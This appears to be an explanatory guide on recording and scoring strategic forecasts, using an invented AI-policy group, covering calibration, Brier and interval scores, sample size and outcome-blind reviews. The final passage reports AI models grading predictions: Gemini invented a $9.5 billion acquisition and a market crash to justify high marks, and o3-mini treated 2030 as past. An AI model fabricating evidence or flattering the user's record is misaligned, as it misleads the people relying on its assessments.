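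A separate group of 11 experts, who were much more worried about AI, also rated the shortlist. Questions due by 2030 would remove only 0.6% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 5.9% for later ones. Many people who set AI safety strategy hold similar views, so they may struggle to find early signs that would change their minds about the largest risks. They should have less trouble with narrower beliefs, such as whether Congress wants a draft bill.

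Worried and sceptical people may also need different questions. In a companion study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the most informative questions for the worried group were mostly about alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), while those for the sceptics were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. At Fernhill, the colleague who started at 85% on prediction 1 and the one who started at 30% should each name a sign that would change their estimate.

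A conditional forecast does not show what causes what. The worried experts put extinction at 17% on average, and would roughly double that if AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising, because such a shock might make people safer by frightening governments into acting. Both views can be right, because the event would raise the estimate by showing that AI is dangerous, even if its effect was to reduce the danger. The researchers had not asked people to separate what the event would show from what it would cause. A strategist has to, because a plan works only through what it causes. If bills with famous sponsors usually pass, that may be because famous sponsors choose bills that were going to pass anyway, in which case recruiting one would not help Fernhill much.

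### The option nobody tried

Suppose Fernhill's bill fails. The director can grade her forecasts about it, but she cannot know what would have happened if she had instead advised the larger group that was already drafting a bill. She might have thought there was a 55% chance of getting a Fernhill clause into that group's bill. Nobody can grade that forecast, because Fernhill never joined the group.

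Decision journals are meant to improve choices between options, but a strategist can grade only her predictions about the option she chose. Better wording cannot solve this problem. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy's choices depended on judging what would happen if it made a grant and what would happen if it did not. It can observe only one of these outcomes. A strategist could be perfectly calibrated about every option she chooses and still choose badly each time if she underrates the options she turns down.

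The missing results also distort the record that remains. Suppose an organisation often chooses between two options that each have a 40% chance of success. Its estimate for each is equally likely to be 30% or 50%, independently of the other, so its estimates are right on average. It picks the option with the higher estimate. In three cases out of four, at least one option has an estimate of 50%, so the chosen options have an average estimate of 45% but succeed only 40% of the time. The organisation will look overconfident because most of the low estimates that would have balanced the high ones belong to options it never tried.

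Dai and colleagues had a related problem, because they could see how betting odds moved after the answer that occurred but not how they would have moved after the other one. To deal with this, they averaged over hundreds of questions, and they accept that the method cannot give the value of any single question. The method also assumes that events decide which answer appears. In a decision journal, the author chooses which option to try, and does so for reasons, so averaging would not remove the problem even if Fernhill had hundreds of decisions.

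Recording forecasts for both options is the easiest partial remedy. If the director writes 40% for her own bill and 55% for the larger group's, a reviewer can see that she gave up 15 percentage points for more control over the text. The reviewer can also check some of her assumptions about the rejected option, such as whether the larger group's bill gets introduced without Fernhill. But the 15-point gap can't be checked, so she could write 20% for the option she dislikes and no result would prove her wrong.

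Comparable organisations give some idea of what would have happened under the other choice. Fernhill could predict now how the larger group will do, and look for another small research group that kept all its staff on research. But organisations usually choose differently because they differ in other ways. If the larger group succeeds, its better contacts may be the reason, and Fernhill might have added nothing or even got in the way. With only one or two comparisons, the results could also easily be due to luck.

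Staged commitments let an organisation try more than one option before it chooses. For three months, two of Fernhill's people could draft a bill while two others advised the larger group. Fernhill would then have real results from both, and could still send everyone back to research. But two people may fail at something that four could do, and three months is long enough to measure how many meetings they get but not how many laws pass. A poor early draft could also put off offices that would have welcomed a good one. Staging takes time, which the director believes she does not have, and it does not work for choices that cannot be divided or undone. An organisation that makes many similar, closely matched choices, such as a funder with hundreds of applicants, could pick some at random and compare the results, but this would not suit Fernhill's reorganisation, which will probably happen only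 once.

Outside opinion can fill part of the gap. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements about questions that are hard to score objectively, including how much good a measure would do. Fernhill could ask a panel which option looked better and compare its view with theirs. This might expose an eccentric estimate, but if the panel shares the director's mistake, she will still score well.

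### The pull towards easy questions

People who write their own questions can look accurate by choosing easy ones. Muehlhauser gives the example of predicting that the world's population will be above 5 billion in ten years. They can even seem impressively well calibrated by giving each toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads.

People told to make gradable predictions tend to drift, not necessarily dishonestly, towards things that somebody already counts, because it is easiest to write clear rules about them. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that the clear-cut questions in forecasting tournaments do not represent the messiness of real situations. Gradable questions can also be of little use. In the study by Dai and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the eight models, wrote gradable questions 94% of the time, slightly more often than the much newer GPT-5.4. But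 the answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's questions did not move the betting odds significantly more than the passing of time did.

Organisations are especially tempted to make predictions about their own work. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has forecast the results of its own unfinished analyses, and Fernhill's prediction 3 is of the same kind. Fernhill's staff control most of what determines whether it comes true, and if they are about to miss the March deadline, they can send out a weak draft to meet it. The prediction is still worth keeping, because if it fails, the reviewer will know that Fernhill never properly tested whether Congress wanted the text. But with six predictions like it, Fernhill would score well without learning whether its strategy was right.

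Fernhill can counter this by having the staff agree on the list of questions before anyone gives a probability, and by letting the colleague with the most doubts write some of them. The staff should replace any question whose answer would not affect Fernhill's next step. McCaslin and colleagues also adjusted thresholds when a yes or a no looked too certain. Fernhill could do this with prediction 3 by raising the threshold from three offices to five.

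The list may omit the plan's most important belief. Fernhill's plan assumes that a law requiring outside tests would make AI safer, but none of its six predictions checks this. Muehlhauser accepts that people will sometimes knowingly make forecasts that nobody may ever be able to judge. The director should likewise record this belief, with her reasons and a note that it is ungraded, so that nobody later takes a good score on the six predictions as evidence for it.

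## Scoring the predictions and knowing when the numbers mean something

A prediction is settled once its deadline has passed and someone has marked it true or false. Suppose that by the end of 2029 Fernhill has twenty settled predictions. The staff gave ten of them a 90% chance and the other ten a 60% chance, and six in each group came true. The staff want to know whether they have been overconfident, and whether twenty predictions are enough to tell.

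### Drawing up a calibration table

A calibration table groups predictions by their stated probability and sets that probability beside the share that came true.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 30 points |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0 points |

Many people draw this as a graph, with the stated probability along the bottom and the share of predictions that came true up the side. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. Fernhill's 60% point is on the diagonal, but its 90% point is far below it.

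A real journal will also contain predictions at 55%, 70% and 85%, so the staff will have to group neighbouring probabilities and compare each group's average probability with the share of its predictions that came true. The choice of groups can change the results a lot. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, graphed one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with nine, ten and eleven equal groups, and the three graphs looked drastically different. Their remedy merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher probabilities came true less often than the lower ones. A small team can instead fix three or four wide groups before it looks at the results.

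Fernhill can also fill the groups faster by reversing every prediction below 50%, so that a 40% chance of a bill becomes a 60% chance of no bill. But this can hide optimism. If outcomes Fernhill wants and rates at 40% happen only 20% of the time, the reversed predictions will come true 80% of the time at a stated 60%, which looks like too little confidence. Predictions about the organisation's own success therefore need a separate table in which none are reversed.

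### The Brier score

The Brier score summarizes a whole record of predictions by averaging the squared differences between each stated probability and its outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Brier devised the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He counted the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his version runs from 0 to 2. Some researchers still use that scale, so their published scores are twice what the 0 to 1 version would give.

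At Fernhill, each 90% prediction adds 0.01 if it came true and 0.81 if it failed. Each 60% prediction adds 0.16 or 0.36. The score is

(6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 20 = 0.285.

If the staff had said 60% for all twenty, they would have scored 0.24. They could not have known in advance that 60% was the right number, but even saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

### What the three parts of the score mean

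In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. The supplement to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment on teaching people to judge probabilities, derives the split with school algebra.

Take one group of predictions with stated probability p, of which a share q came true. The true ones each add (1 − p)² and the false ones each add p², so the group's average is

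q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the square of the gap in the calibration table. The term q(1 − q) is the score the group would have received if the staff had predicted q every time. For Fernhill's 90% group the two terms are 0.09 and 0.24, and for its 60% group they are 0 and 0.24.

Now average over the groups, giving each a weight equal to its share of the predictions. Let b be the base rate, here the share of all the predictions that came true. Since q averages out at b, the average of q(1 − q) is b minus the average of q². The average of (q − b)² is the average of q² minus b². Substituting one into the other gives

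average of q(1 − q) = b(1 − b) − average of (q − b)².

So the whole score is

Brier score = average of (p − q)² − average of (q − b)² + b(1 − b),

or miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty. Fernhill's miscalibration is half of 0.09, or 0.045. Its resolution is 0, because both groups came true at the base rate of 60%. Its uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The total is 0.285, as before.

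Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a way to calculate the same parts in a spreadsheet. You score the original predictions, then score them again with each probability replaced by the share of predictions in its group that came true, and a third time with each replaced by the base rate. Fernhill's scores are 0.285, 0.24 and 0.24. The first score minus the second is the miscalibration, the third minus the second is the resolution, and the third is the uncertainty.

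Miscalibration is the easiest part to correct. When Fernhill's staff feel 90% sure, they can write a lower number. That would improve the score but would not help them choose between plans. Their resolution would still be zero, because the things they felt sure of came true no more often than the things they doubted. To improve resolution, they need better information, for example from a frank conversation with a congressional office before they predict what it will do. Uncertainty depends on which questions they asked and is highest when half of the predictions come true.

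A better team could have had the same twelve successes and a very different score. If nine of its ten predictions at 90% and three of its ten at 30% had come true, its miscalibration would be 0 and its resolution 0.09, for a score of 0.15. Most records fall between these extremes. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* works through 64 invented predictions with a score of 0.199. That score is 0.012 for miscalibration, minus 0.061 for resolution, plus 0.249 for uncertainty. Two of the eight events the forecaster called impossible happened, but her probabilities still separated likely events from unlikely ones fairly well.

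Two forecasters with the same resolution can differ in usefulness. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* compares two that are both perfectly calibrated. One forecasts 0% in a sixth of cases, 100% in another sixth and 50% in the rest. The other forecasts about 21% in half of the cases and 79% in the other half. Both have a resolution of 0.083. If each case is a project that costs a quarter of what success is worth, the first forecaster's advice is worth slightly more. If it costs half, the second's is worth much more, because a forecast of 50% then gives no reason to go ahead or to stop. Strategists should therefore look most closely at how their forecasts perform near the probabilities at which they would change course. Fernhill has promised to reopen its decision if its estimate for prediction 1 falls below 40%, so it matters a good deal whether things it calls 40% likely happen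 40% of the time.

### Why it pays to state one's real belief

Suppose the director believes that a bill has a 70% chance and wonders whether to write something bolder. If she writes r, the algebra above gives her an expected score of

(r − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3.

The second term is 0.21 whatever she writes, and she makes the first term zero by writing 70%. Writing 90% would raise her expected score to 0.25, and writing 100% to 0.30. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if nobody can expect a better score by stating something other than their real belief, and strictly proper if stating anything else gives a worse expected score.

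Averaging the gaps without squaring them is not a proper scoring rule. If the director believed an event was 70% likely, she would expect an average gap of 0.42 by writing 70% but only 0.30 by writing 100%, so she would score best by claiming certainty.

Gneiting and Raftery show how much damage an improper rule can do. They took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The runs varied too little, so the forecasts needed a wider spread. Under four proper rules, the best-scoring spread was 1.6 to 2.4 times the original. Under two improper rules that seem reasonable, it was 5% of the original or less. One of those two rules rewards a forecaster for the probability placed within one millibar of the true value. Anyone who trained on the improper rules would have learned to make their forecasts far too narrow.

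Prizes can also give people a reason to misstate their probabilities, even under a proper rule. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes football prediction tournaments in his mathematics department at York. A player in second place near the end has reason to exaggerate, because only a lucky long shot will win. One year MacKay was leading and gave more cautious probabilities than he believed, to protect his lead. Fernhill should not reward whoever has the best score, or promise a bonus for any score below 0.2.

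### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors far more heavily. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better.

| Stated probability | Brier, if true | Brier, if false | Logarithmic, if true | Logarithmic, if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
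| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

One failed prediction made with 100% confidence makes an average logarithmic score infinitely bad, and no later predictions can repair it. MacKay compares this to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. Fernhill's average logarithmic score is 0.83, which is worse than the 0.67 from saying 60% every time.

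For a small team the Brier score is the better default, because one careless "100%" that turns out wrong does not outweigh all the other predictions. The logarithmic score is more useful for planning around rare disasters, because it separates very small probabilities more clearly. If something happens that one person called 1% likely and another called 0.01% likely, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2.

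The logarithmic score also suits predictions with several possible outcomes, like the four in Fernhill's journal entry. In one of MacKay's examples, a forecaster gives Brazil a 55% chance of beating Ghana, with 45% for a draw and 0% for a loss. Another gives 50%, 30% and 20%. Brazil wins, but the second forecaster gets the better Brier score because she spread her remaining probability more evenly. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the actual result.

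### How many predictions are enough

Six out of ten looks bad for someone who said 90%, but well-calibrated people have unlucky years. If each prediction really had a 90% chance and they were independent of one another, the chance of exactly k successes in n would be

C(n, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k succeed. For six out of ten this is 210 × 0.531 × 0.0001, or 1.1%. Adding the chances of five, four and fewer brings it to about 1.3%. In most spreadsheets, BINOM.DIST(6, 10, 0.9, TRUE) does the whole sum.

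Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation for Fernhill's result. It would be much more plausible if the staff had made only five such predictions and three had come true. The success rate would still be 60%, but someone whose 90% estimates were accurate would get three or fewer out of five right about 8% of the time.

Even with ten predictions, Fernhill has learned only that its 90% was too high, not by how much. If the true rate were 30%, six or more predictions would come true about 5% of the time. If it were 85%, six or fewer would come true about as often, so any rate between the two is a reasonable guess. The evidence on resolution is even weaker. If predictions in the 90% group really had an 80% chance of coming true and those in the 60% group had a 60% chance, the 90% group would still do no better than the 60% group about 22% of the time.

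Milder overconfidence takes far more data to detect. The table compares a forecaster whose 90% predictions come true 90% of the time in the long run with one whose 90% predictions come true only 80% of the time.

| Predictions at 90% | Warning sign | Chance of the sign if 90% is right | Chance of the sign if the truth is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 or fewer true | 1.3% | 12% |
| 50 | 40 or fewer true | 2.5% | 56% |
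| 100 | 84 or fewer true | 4.0% | 87% |

With ten predictions, Fernhill would usually miss an error of this size. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that researchers often need 100 or more judgements to estimate one person's miscalibration. Few strategists will settle that many important predictions in a decade. They can reach that number sooner by adding small predictions that settle quickly about the same kinds of things, or by pooling a team's record, though one person's overconfidence and another's caution can cancel out in a pooled record.

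When a group mixes several probabilities, the formula above no longer applies. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) solves this by resampling. A computer draws random outcomes as if every stated probability were right, repeats this many times, and draws a bar on the graph to show how far chance alone tends to move each point. A point outside its bar suggests a cause other than chance. But a team that checks ten groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of at least one, so it should not draw a conclusion from a single odd group.

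Small samples also distort the three-way split. If all twenty predictions had different probabilities and each formed its own group, the share that came true in each group would be either 0% or 100%. Resolution would then look perfect even for someone who had picked the probabilities at random.

### Predictions that share a cause

These calculations assume that the predictions are independent, and strategic predictions rarely are. Suppose that the four failures in Fernhill's 90% group all depended on an AI company releasing a model by June, and the company released it in September. Fernhill then made one mistake that was counted four times. If the six successes were independent, the group contains seven separate events, and Fernhill was wrong about one. Someone whose 90% predictions come true 90% of the time would get at least one of seven wrong 52% of the time, so the group provides almost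 no evidence of overconfidence.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a paper on drawing repeated answers from AI models, proves a formula that applies here too. If n predictions have the same chance of success and every pair has a correlation of ρ (0 if their outcomes are unrelated, 1 if they always succeed or fail together), they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten predictions are worth 3.6. With 0.5, they are worth 1.8. Adding more of the same kind soon stops helping. An equivalent formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows that at a correlation of 0.2 it takes 16 judgements to equal four independent ones, and no number will equal five.

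When predictions depend on the same cause, a forecaster can score better or worse than her skill warrants. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025 who thinks the presidential election is a toss-up. If this forecaster picks a winner and answers every question as if that result were certain, she has a 50% chance of an excellent score and will top the rankings far more often than one who reports honest probabilities. A strategist whose predictions all assume that AI will advance quickly is making much the same bet, even if she believes her probabilities, so her record mostly tests that one assumption.

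The designers of forecasting tests try to avoid this by choosing questions carefully. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists minimal correlation between outcomes among the main qualities of a good question set. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasters, uses questions on many subjects, but its documentation notes that treating them as independent may still overstate the certainty of its comparisons. Fernhill has less choice because its predictions have to be about its own plan. It can add a journal column for the main thing each prediction depends on, and fill it in before any results are known. If the staff wait until afterwards, they are likely to group their failures under common causes but count their successes separately. Predictions 1 and 2 would go under "speed of AI progress", and predictions 4 and 5 under "Congress wants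 our bill".

### Why scores on different questions cannot be compared

A score depends on how hard the questions are as well as on the forecaster's skill. A forecaster who states the base rate every day scores 0.25 in a town where it rains on half of all days, but 0.09 in a town where it rains on one day in ten. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives a score of 0.217 for Open Philanthropy's grant forecasts, but we can't conclude from this that its staff forecast better than Fernhill's. Fernhill also can't conclude from a falling score that it has improved, because it may have asked easier questions.

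Forecasters often try to correct for this with a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to that of a simple reference forecast. Fernhill's skill score against a constant 60% forecast is 1 − 0.285/0.24, or about −0.19, so the reference did better. Skill scores are useful within one set of questions, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally not proper, and MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments about different events.

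People can be compared fairly when they answer the same questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) studied users of a forecasting website who chose their own questions. To adjust for differences in difficulty, the researchers took each person's score on a question, subtracted the average score on that question and divided by how widely the scores varied. All eight people at Fernhill write down a probability for each prediction, so Fernhill can compare them directly, but it cannot treat a small lead as skill until many predictions have settled.

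### Grading ranges

Fernhill was 80% sure that between 2 and 12 congressional offices would ask for a second meeting. A single range can only succeed or fail, but over many such ranges, about 80% should contain the answer. The reef researchers judged their groups' ranges this way. The binomial check also applies to ranges. If they were the right width, five or fewer in ten would contain the answer about 3% of the time. It also helps to record whether each miss fell above or below the range, since an 80% range usually leaves a 10% chance on each side.

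Counting successes is easy to game, even by accident. Someone could give eight very wide ranges and two very narrow ones and be right exactly 80% of the time. Gneiting and Raftery recommend an interval score that takes width into account. For an 80% range, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the answer falls outside the range, and lower scores are better.

| Range for second meetings | Score if 6 offices ask | Score if 14 offices ask |
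|---|---|---|
| 2 to 12 | 10 | 10 + 10 × 2 = 30 |
| 4 to 7 | 3 | 3 + 10 × 7 = 73 |

The multiplier of ten makes the rule proper. Moving the top of the range up by one always adds a one-point penalty. It avoids ten penalty points if the answer lies above the new top, so the move is worth making if the chance of that is more than 10%. For a 90% range, which leaves 5% on each side, the multiplier is 20.

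In a simulation with 100,000 forecasts per method, Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of making 95% ranges. All three methods' ranges contained the actual outcome about 95% of the time, but the method that ignored the latest information scored 16.1 on average, while the best scored 9.6 (lower is better). The method with the narrowest ranges did not score best, because its ranges were narrowest just when the outcome was least certain.

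An interval score has the same units as the quantity being predicted, so Fernhill cannot average a score in meetings with a score in dollars. It can use the score to compare colleagues' ranges for the same quantity, and it can check calibration across all its ranges by counting how many contained the actual result.

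## Reviewing the record: who grades, and how to separate luck from judgement

Fernhill can learn from its scores that its staff were too sure of themselves, but not which belief misled them or whether a failed decision was a bad one. To find that out, the staff have to go back to the entries and discuss them. They should do this in a fixed order, because once people start talking about how something turned out, they find it hard to judge anything else.

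### The review meeting

Before the meeting, one person settles every prediction that has come due, using only its written rule. It should be someone who did not write the entry. Here is what she might bring to Fernhill's first review, on 1 July 2027 (the results are invented):

| Prediction | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| We send a complete draft bill to at least three congressional offices by 31 March: 85% | Staff sent a draft, checked by a lawyer, to four offices on 26 March | True |
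| AI agents repeat our pilot study, and both outside judges rate their report at least as good as ours: 60% | One judge preferred the agents' report and the other preferred Fernhill's | False |
| Between 2 and 12 offices ask for a second meeting by 30 June: 80% | Two offices asked | Inside the range |

The meeting starts with the entry rather than these marks. Someone reads out the reasons, the assumptions and the rejected alternatives, and everyone privately writes down whether the reasoning was sound given what Fernhill knew on 1 December 2026. Most will already roughly know how things went, and the experiments on outcome bias suggest that this will affect their ratings even if they try to ignore it. To get one opinion that is less biased by the outcome, Fernhill can send the entry, without the results, to an outsider who has not followed the project.

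The staff then ask which assumption failed. The researchers did learn to draft a bill in three months, so that assumption held. The assumption that offices would take a draft from Fernhill looks doubtful, since only half of those that received it wanted to talk again. The split verdict on the AI agents is slight evidence against the director's date for powerful AI. Checking each assumption is more useful than asking whether the plan was right, because people can argue about that for an hour without learning anything.

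Last, they decide what to change. In this case the entry already commits them to moving two people back to research if fewer than three offices asked for a second meeting. Only two offices asked, and the director may feel that this is close enough. She can still propose keeping all four people on the bill, but that is a new decision and needs its own entry, with its own reasons and probabilities. The staff also add new estimates for the predictions that are still open. Sometimes nothing should change, and the notes should record that too.

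### Sound and unsound reasoning, good and bad results

Reviewers can distinguish luck from judgement by rating the reasoning and the result separately. That gives four combinations, shown here with smaller decisions from Fernhill's year.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | Fernhill paid a lawyer to check its draft bill, because a serious error would have cost it the trust of every office. She found a clause that contradicted an existing law. | Fernhill hired a researcher after a successful trial week and two strong references, and was 85% sure she would stay a year. She left after three months to look after her father. |
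| **Unsound reasoning** | The director signed a two-year lease before a funder had approved the grant that would pay for it, because the landlord was pressing her. The grant came through. | The director promised a funder the annual report by September without asking the people who were writing it. They finished in December. |

Fernhill is most likely to overlook the lease decision, because people rarely review decisions that turned out well. If the funder had said no, Fernhill might have had to lay off staff to pay the rent. It should respond as if that had happened, for example by making a rule against signing leases before funding is certain.

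The hire calls for the opposite response, because Fernhill had allowed for a 15% chance that the researcher would leave, and it will lose good candidates if it now demands two-year commitments from everyone. For the late report, the reviewers should check that the flaw in the reasoning caused the bad result. Asking the writers would not have helped if they would also have said September. The lawyer's check would have been just as sensible if she had found nothing.

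One result is rarely enough to tell whether a judgement was good. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who loses a battle he expected to win, perhaps through poor judgement or bad luck. The usual remedy is to look at many judgements together, as Fernhill can with its hires. If three of the first five people it was 85% sure about leave within a year, bad luck is a poor explanation, because three or more would leave only about 3% of the time if the 85% estimate were right.

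"Sound but unlucky" is also a convenient verdict on one's own failures. A simple check is to count the successes whose reasoning the reviewers judged unsound. If there are none after twenty decisions, the reviewers are probably still judging by results.

### How people grade themselves too kindly

In his 2005 book on expert predictions, Tetlock described how experts defended themselves when an event they had confidently predicted did not happen. Some argued that the conditions for their forecast had never been met, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Others thought the event had almost happened, that they were wrong only about the timing, or that they had made "the right mistake" by guarding against the worse danger.

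Any of these defences can be true. A conditional forecast is void if its condition fails, for example. But experts used the defences more readily after failures than after successes, so reviewers who want to accept "it almost happened" should also ask whether the predictions that came true almost failed. Fernhill's range for second meetings succeeded because two offices asked, and with one fewer it would have failed.

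The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known example of generous self-grading. His 1990s book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world of 2009 in detail. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for that year and marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. He treated the "essentially correct" ones as successes, which gave him a success rate of 86%. The blogger Luu notes that other people often repeat this figure.

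Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the same book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Armstrong gave each of them the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early would not all have graded the same part of the book. They rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers, recruited through another website, was harsher, at 30% and 57%.

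Much of the difference comes from how the graders read vague words. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, partly because people carried small devices in their pockets, and gave the example of a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on the desk, and he expected chips with several processors to make up the rest. In an earlier trial, *Kurzweil's predictions*, Armstrong graded ten of the predictions before looking at Kurzweil's marks, then found that Kurzweil had read nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour.

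Kurzweil also excused predictions that he expected to come true a few years late. He defends this with a scene from a film he made, in which a computer fails the Turing test (passing for a human in conversation) in 2029 but passes it in 2033. If that happened, he would lose a real bet on the 2029 date, but he thinks his vision would still be essentially correct, because his critics expect the event to take centuries if it happens at all.

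That is a reasonable way to compare two views of the distant future, but a bad way for Fernhill to grade prediction 1. The director moved four people because she thought AI would be able to replace researchers by December 2028, when the research programme was due to finish. If AI can't do that until 2032, the programme would have had four years to be useful, and her reason for cutting it was wrong.

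The two sets of grades are not perfectly comparable. Readers of Armstrong's results pointed out that the volunteers may not have heard of the newest products, and that a failed prediction counts several times if the grader splits it into several statements. Splitting can also help a forecaster. One volunteer marked "intelligent roads are in use" as false but had to mark the accompanying statement, that local roads were still mostly conventional, as true. Kurzweil's own total changed with the way he counted. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier assessment of the same book in which he counted only 108 predictions and marked 102 (94%) as correct or essentially correct.

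These problems could explain part of the gap between 86% and 42%, but hardly all of it. Armstrong found Kurzweil's self-assessment very poor but still thought him an acceptable forecaster, because the predictions were not simple yes-or-no questions and getting even 30% right was much better than chance.

### Partial credit and missing grades

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its authors grade in the following edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. A partial is a prediction that was broadly right but failed a specific condition, such as the size of the event. The success rate is 48% if partials count as misses and 67% if they count as hits.

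| Credit for each partial | All 69 predictions | The 10 made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 20% |
| Half | 57% | 45% |
| Full | 67% | 70% |

Half of the predictions made in 2025 were partials, compared with 8 of the 59 earlier ones. That year was easily the worst in the record if only full hits count, but slightly better than 2018 if partials get half credit.

The State of AI Report grades its predictions much more strictly than Kurzweil graded his. It does not edit a prediction after publishing it, gives a reason for every grade, and warns readers to be suspicious of partial grades. It also counts predictions that come true late as misses. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. It graded this as a miss, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022.

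Fernhill can avoid most partial grades because its settlement rules allow only true or false. A near miss is worth describing in the notes because it may help explain what went wrong, but it should not affect the score. If a rule proves ambiguous, the staff can calculate the score with the prediction marked true and again with it marked false, and report both results.

A review should list every prediction that was due and give the number left ungraded beside the score, because leaving out unclear predictions can make a record look better than it is. Suppose the staff decided that two of the four failures among their 90% predictions were too unclear to grade. Their Brier score would improve from 0.285 to 0.227, and they would seem to do better than someone who always says 50% and scores 0.25.

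### Bringing in outside graders

People who score their own forecasts, as grant staff at Open Philanthropy do, have more reason to be lenient than outsiders. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. For *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside volunteer spent about an hour grading 35 predictions from the story's sections on 2022 to 2024. The volunteer judged 19 fully right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. The share that was fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024.

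The volunteer scored each prediction from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty. A difficulty of 1 meant that the prediction was already generally known, 3 that it was speculative but followed a trend, and 5 that there was no trend to go on. Scoring difficulty helps to show when a high success rate comes from easy predictions. Luu, for example, gives the economist Bryan Caplan a 100% record, but attributes it mostly to very conservative predictions and to betting against other people's bad ones. Kokotajlo's errors look more forgivable when difficulty is considered, because every prediction that was plainly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3.

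The volunteer also multiplied the two scores, which works less well because a wrong prediction gets zero whether it was a daring guess or a denial of something everyone knew. And the volunteer rated difficulty in 2025, when hindsight could make a good guess from 2021 look obvious. Fernhill could ask an outsider to give a probability for each prediction on the day the staff make it. If the staff say 80%, the outsider says 30% and the event happens, the record will suggest that the staff saw something the outsider missed.

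Outside graders make mistakes as well. One reader noticed that the volunteer's totals for the ambiguous and wrong predictions were each one too low. Another pointed out that an AI model cited in support of a prediction about computing power had used less than a tenth of the predicted amount, and suggested a better example, which the volunteer accepted. The readers could catch these errors only because the volunteer had published the evidence with the grades.

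AI models are a quick and cheap alternative, and Ajeya Cotra has used two of them to help score her own forecasts about AI. The volunteer tried o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, on Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 and 2023. It found two predictions that the volunteer had overlooked. But its correctness scores differed from the volunteer's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, and it graded a prediction about 2030 as if that year had already happened. It had no web access, and the volunteer expected a version with web search to do much better.

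Web search did not prevent serious errors in another trial. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, Dan Taylor-Watt asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to research and grade his sixteen predictions for 2025, and they gave him overall marks of 6, 6.8 and 8 out of 10. He had predicted that Microsoft or Amazon would buy a major AI start-up. ChatGPT gave this 1 and Claude gave it 0, but Gemini gave it 10, claiming falsely that Microsoft had bought a company called Synapse AI for $9.5 billion. Gemini also invented a market crash that supported his prediction that the AI investment bubble would start to deflate, and gave that prediction 9.

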